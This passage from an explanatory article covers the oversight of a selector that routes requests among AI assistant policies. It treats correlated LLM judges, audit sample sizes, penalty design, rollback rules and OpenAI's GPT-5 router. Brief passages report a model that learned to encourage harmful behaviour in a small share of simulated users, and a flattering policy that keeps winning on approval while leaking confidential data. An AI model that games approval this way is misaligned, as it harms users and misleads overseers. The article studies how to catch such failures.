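It is tempting to replace the human checkers with several model judges and trust the answers they agree on. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how much that agreement is worth. They compared the judges' choices between pairs of answers with trusted labels and measured $\bar\rho$, the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The number of independent judges that would carry as much information as $n$ correlated ones is about

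$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

The main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each. The correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

More accurate judges shared even more of their errors. Three frontier models from different companies were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one judge alone, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent. Some of this correlation could come from wrong labels, since three good judges would all appear to fail on a mislabelled pair. Random label errors barely changed the result for the ten weaker judges, but wrong labels matter more when judges make few mistakes of their own.

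Errors that judges share can also make a small difference between policies look significant. In the worst-affected category, 28% of samples of 100 pairs gave a significant result only because the test counted every judge's vote as separate evidence. For maths, the figure was at most 2%. By the same reasoning, having ten models grade 400 answers does not increase the sample size beyond 400. If all ten models mistakenly score Friendly higher for its warmth, their unanimous vote reflects one shared error and is not ten independent pieces of evidence.

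Picking judges from different companies didn't help much in these tests. Adding small open-weight models to the three frontier models made the panel's errors more independent, but the larger panel's majority vote on the 400 pairs was less accurate than the frontier models' vote. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes. The company's human audit can serve as that set.

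### Harm that approval can't offset

A random audit often misses rare failures. If 400 answers contain no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 75 harmful answers a month. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, the company would need to check about 3,000 answers and find no serious harm.

A high average can also hide failures concentrated in one group. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, give the example of a cheap model that is right on 99% of requests but wrong on every question about one kind of drug interaction. A router that has to keep 99% of the expensive model's quality could send every request to the cheap one. They propose setting a separate minimum quality for each group of requests, which requires defining the groups and measuring quality in each. Their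 argument is mathematical, and they haven't tested it on live traffic. The same concern applies to the earlier experiment in which a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in 2% of simulated users. A random audit of 400 answers would include only about eight given to those users.

A score penalty is not enough for serious harm, because approval can outweigh it. Suppose each approval adds 1 point and the company subtracts 10 points whenever an answer reveals confidential data. If Friendly does this in one answer per thousand, the penalty lowers its average by 0.01, but its approval lead over Concise is 0.03, so Friendly still wins. The penalty would have to exceed 30 points to change the choice, and a larger approval lead would require a larger penalty. Elbakoury and colleagues make the same point about penalties in general and recommend a hard rule wherever a minimum is essential.

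For the staff assistant, a confirmed leak should remove a policy from the pool until someone has fixed and retested it, however popular it is. Since the random audit will miss most leaks, the company also needs targeted tests before launch and a person who reads every complaint about confidential data.

### Deciding in advance when to go back

The company should write down what will trigger a return to Concise before it sees any results. Afterwards, people can usually find a reason to go ahead despite warnings, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update.

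Suppose the company audits 400 of the selector's answers each month and returns to Concise if fewer than 260 succeed. If the selector is doing as well as Concise, at 71%, this rule gives a false alarm in about 4% of years. If the selector has settled on Friendly, the rule has about a 98% chance of catching the problem in the first month. It has only a 9% chance each month of catching a move to Detailed, but that mistake does much less harm. These figures assume one check a month. Someone who looks at a running average every day and acts on the worst reading will get many more false alarms.

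The trigger should depend on audits instead of ratings, because a department that prefers Concise could otherwise bring it back with a burst of false thumbs-down ratings. The company also has to keep a fixed version of Concise running and practise switching to it. The rule should state who can restart the selector and what evidence they need. That evidence can't be the selector's own score, since the score may have caused the problem.

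### How past choices shape the training data

If a company retrains its policies on the log, the selector influences its own next set of candidates. If the selector sends 98% of requests to Concise, nearly all the approved answers will come from Concise. Retraining all three policies on approved answers would then make Detailed and Friendly more like Concise, and the company would lose the variety that made selection useful.

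The choice of policy can also change who uses the assistant. Suppose Concise answers every request, and half of the code requests disappear because developers give up on it. Code then makes up 15 of every 85 requests, and Concise's overall success rate rises from 71% to 74.7%, although it hasn't improved on any type of request. Detailed's success rate on the same mix would be 66.8%. Concise's lead grows from 3 points to about 8 because its poor answers led developers to stop sending the requests it handles badly.

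Random exploration limits the first effect. If every policy gets at least 5% of requests at random, Detailed answers about 350 drafting and 150 code requests a month. The company can weight those examples by their propensities when it retrains, so that Concise's answers don't dominate. This exploration loses about 7 successes per thousand requests compared with using Concise alone. It doesn't bring back the developers who left, so the company should also track the number of requests by topic. It also doesn't correct undeserved approval, so all three policies would still learn to be warm from an unaudited log.

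### The GPT-5 router

The best-known selector of this kind was the router in ChatGPT, which chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (7 August 2025) says the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI said it kept training the router on three signals: when users switched models, how often they preferred each response, and measured correctness. Neither the announcement nor the GPT-5 system card explains how much each signal counted or whether cost affected the router's choice.

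The router increased the use of reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said shortly after launch that reasoning use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The article adds that most users don't know ChatGPT has different models. If so, the first training signal mostly came from the minority who knew.

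Many users disliked the change. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users complained about a lack of control and that OpenAI claimed to have fixed faulty routing. The Decoder reports that some users suspected OpenAI of sending them to cheaper models to save money. Altman's figures are evidence against this overall, though they don't rule out such cases.

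On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, a cheap plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give maximising choice as the reason, and the company told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat. An unnamed source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer, but OpenAI has published no figures that would confirm this. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost-cutting, which is plausible but is the outlet's interpretation.

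Both outlets add that the withdrawal ended the special routing of conversations with users in distress. According to the release notes, this routing had already changed. The router originally sent such conversations to reasoning models, but on 3 October OpenAI announced that it would send them to an updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, unless the user had chosen a reasoning model. By December, free users had therefore already lost most of the switch to reasoning in these cases. The withdrawal ended the remaining separate route to a model that OpenAI considered suitable. OpenAI justified this by saying that the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. It would still have been safer to keep this route separate from the router for ordinary questions, so that a decision about speed or cost couldn't remove it.

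OpenAI later separated them. On 14 September 2026, it retired automatic switching from Instant to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers too, but said that ChatGPT could still switch for safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes the current system, in which paying users choose how much the model thinks, from Instant upwards, and free and Go users can select Think for harder questions. On Plus and Pro, typing "think harder" no longer changes the level. ChatGPT may still change models automatically when a user reaches a limit, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* describes a setting that adds reasoning automatically, but for most ordinary questions users now make the choice that the router used to make.

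### What counted as success

Whether the router failed depends on what OpenAI wanted from it. It got far more people to use reasoning models, but if the unnamed source is right, it also made some people use ChatGPT less. OpenAI hasn't published data on whether answers became more accurate, so outsiders can't judge the router on what probably matters most to users.

The staff assistant could face the same conflict. Suppose choosing by topic raises the success rate from 71% to 78.5%, but slower answers reduce use by 10%. Where the company used to get 10,000 requests and 7,100 successes, it now gets 9,000 requests and 7,065 successes. The selector is better by success per request, slightly worse by total successes, and clearly worse by daily use. The company's managers have to decide which of these measures matters before launch, preferably together with the people who pay for the models and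 the people who rely on the answers, because improving the algorithm won't resolve that choice.

### Is the selector fit to run?

A company that can't afford regular audits shouldn't run a selector on thumbs-up and thumbs-down alone. It would do better to test the policies once, with careful checks, and keep the winner. For any other operator, a selector is fit to run if all of these are true:

- For any past request, the log gives the available policies and the probability of each.
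- A random comparison group uses the default and is large enough to reveal a loss the operator would care about.
- The operator has worked out how many accounts it would take to change the leading policy.
- People have checked a random sample of the leading policy's answers since its last update.
- Each unacceptable harm has its own test, and a named person can remove a policy that fails it.
- The rule for returning to the default is in writing, and someone has practised the switch.
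- The people in charge have agreed which measure decides when approval, correctness, cost and daily use conflict.
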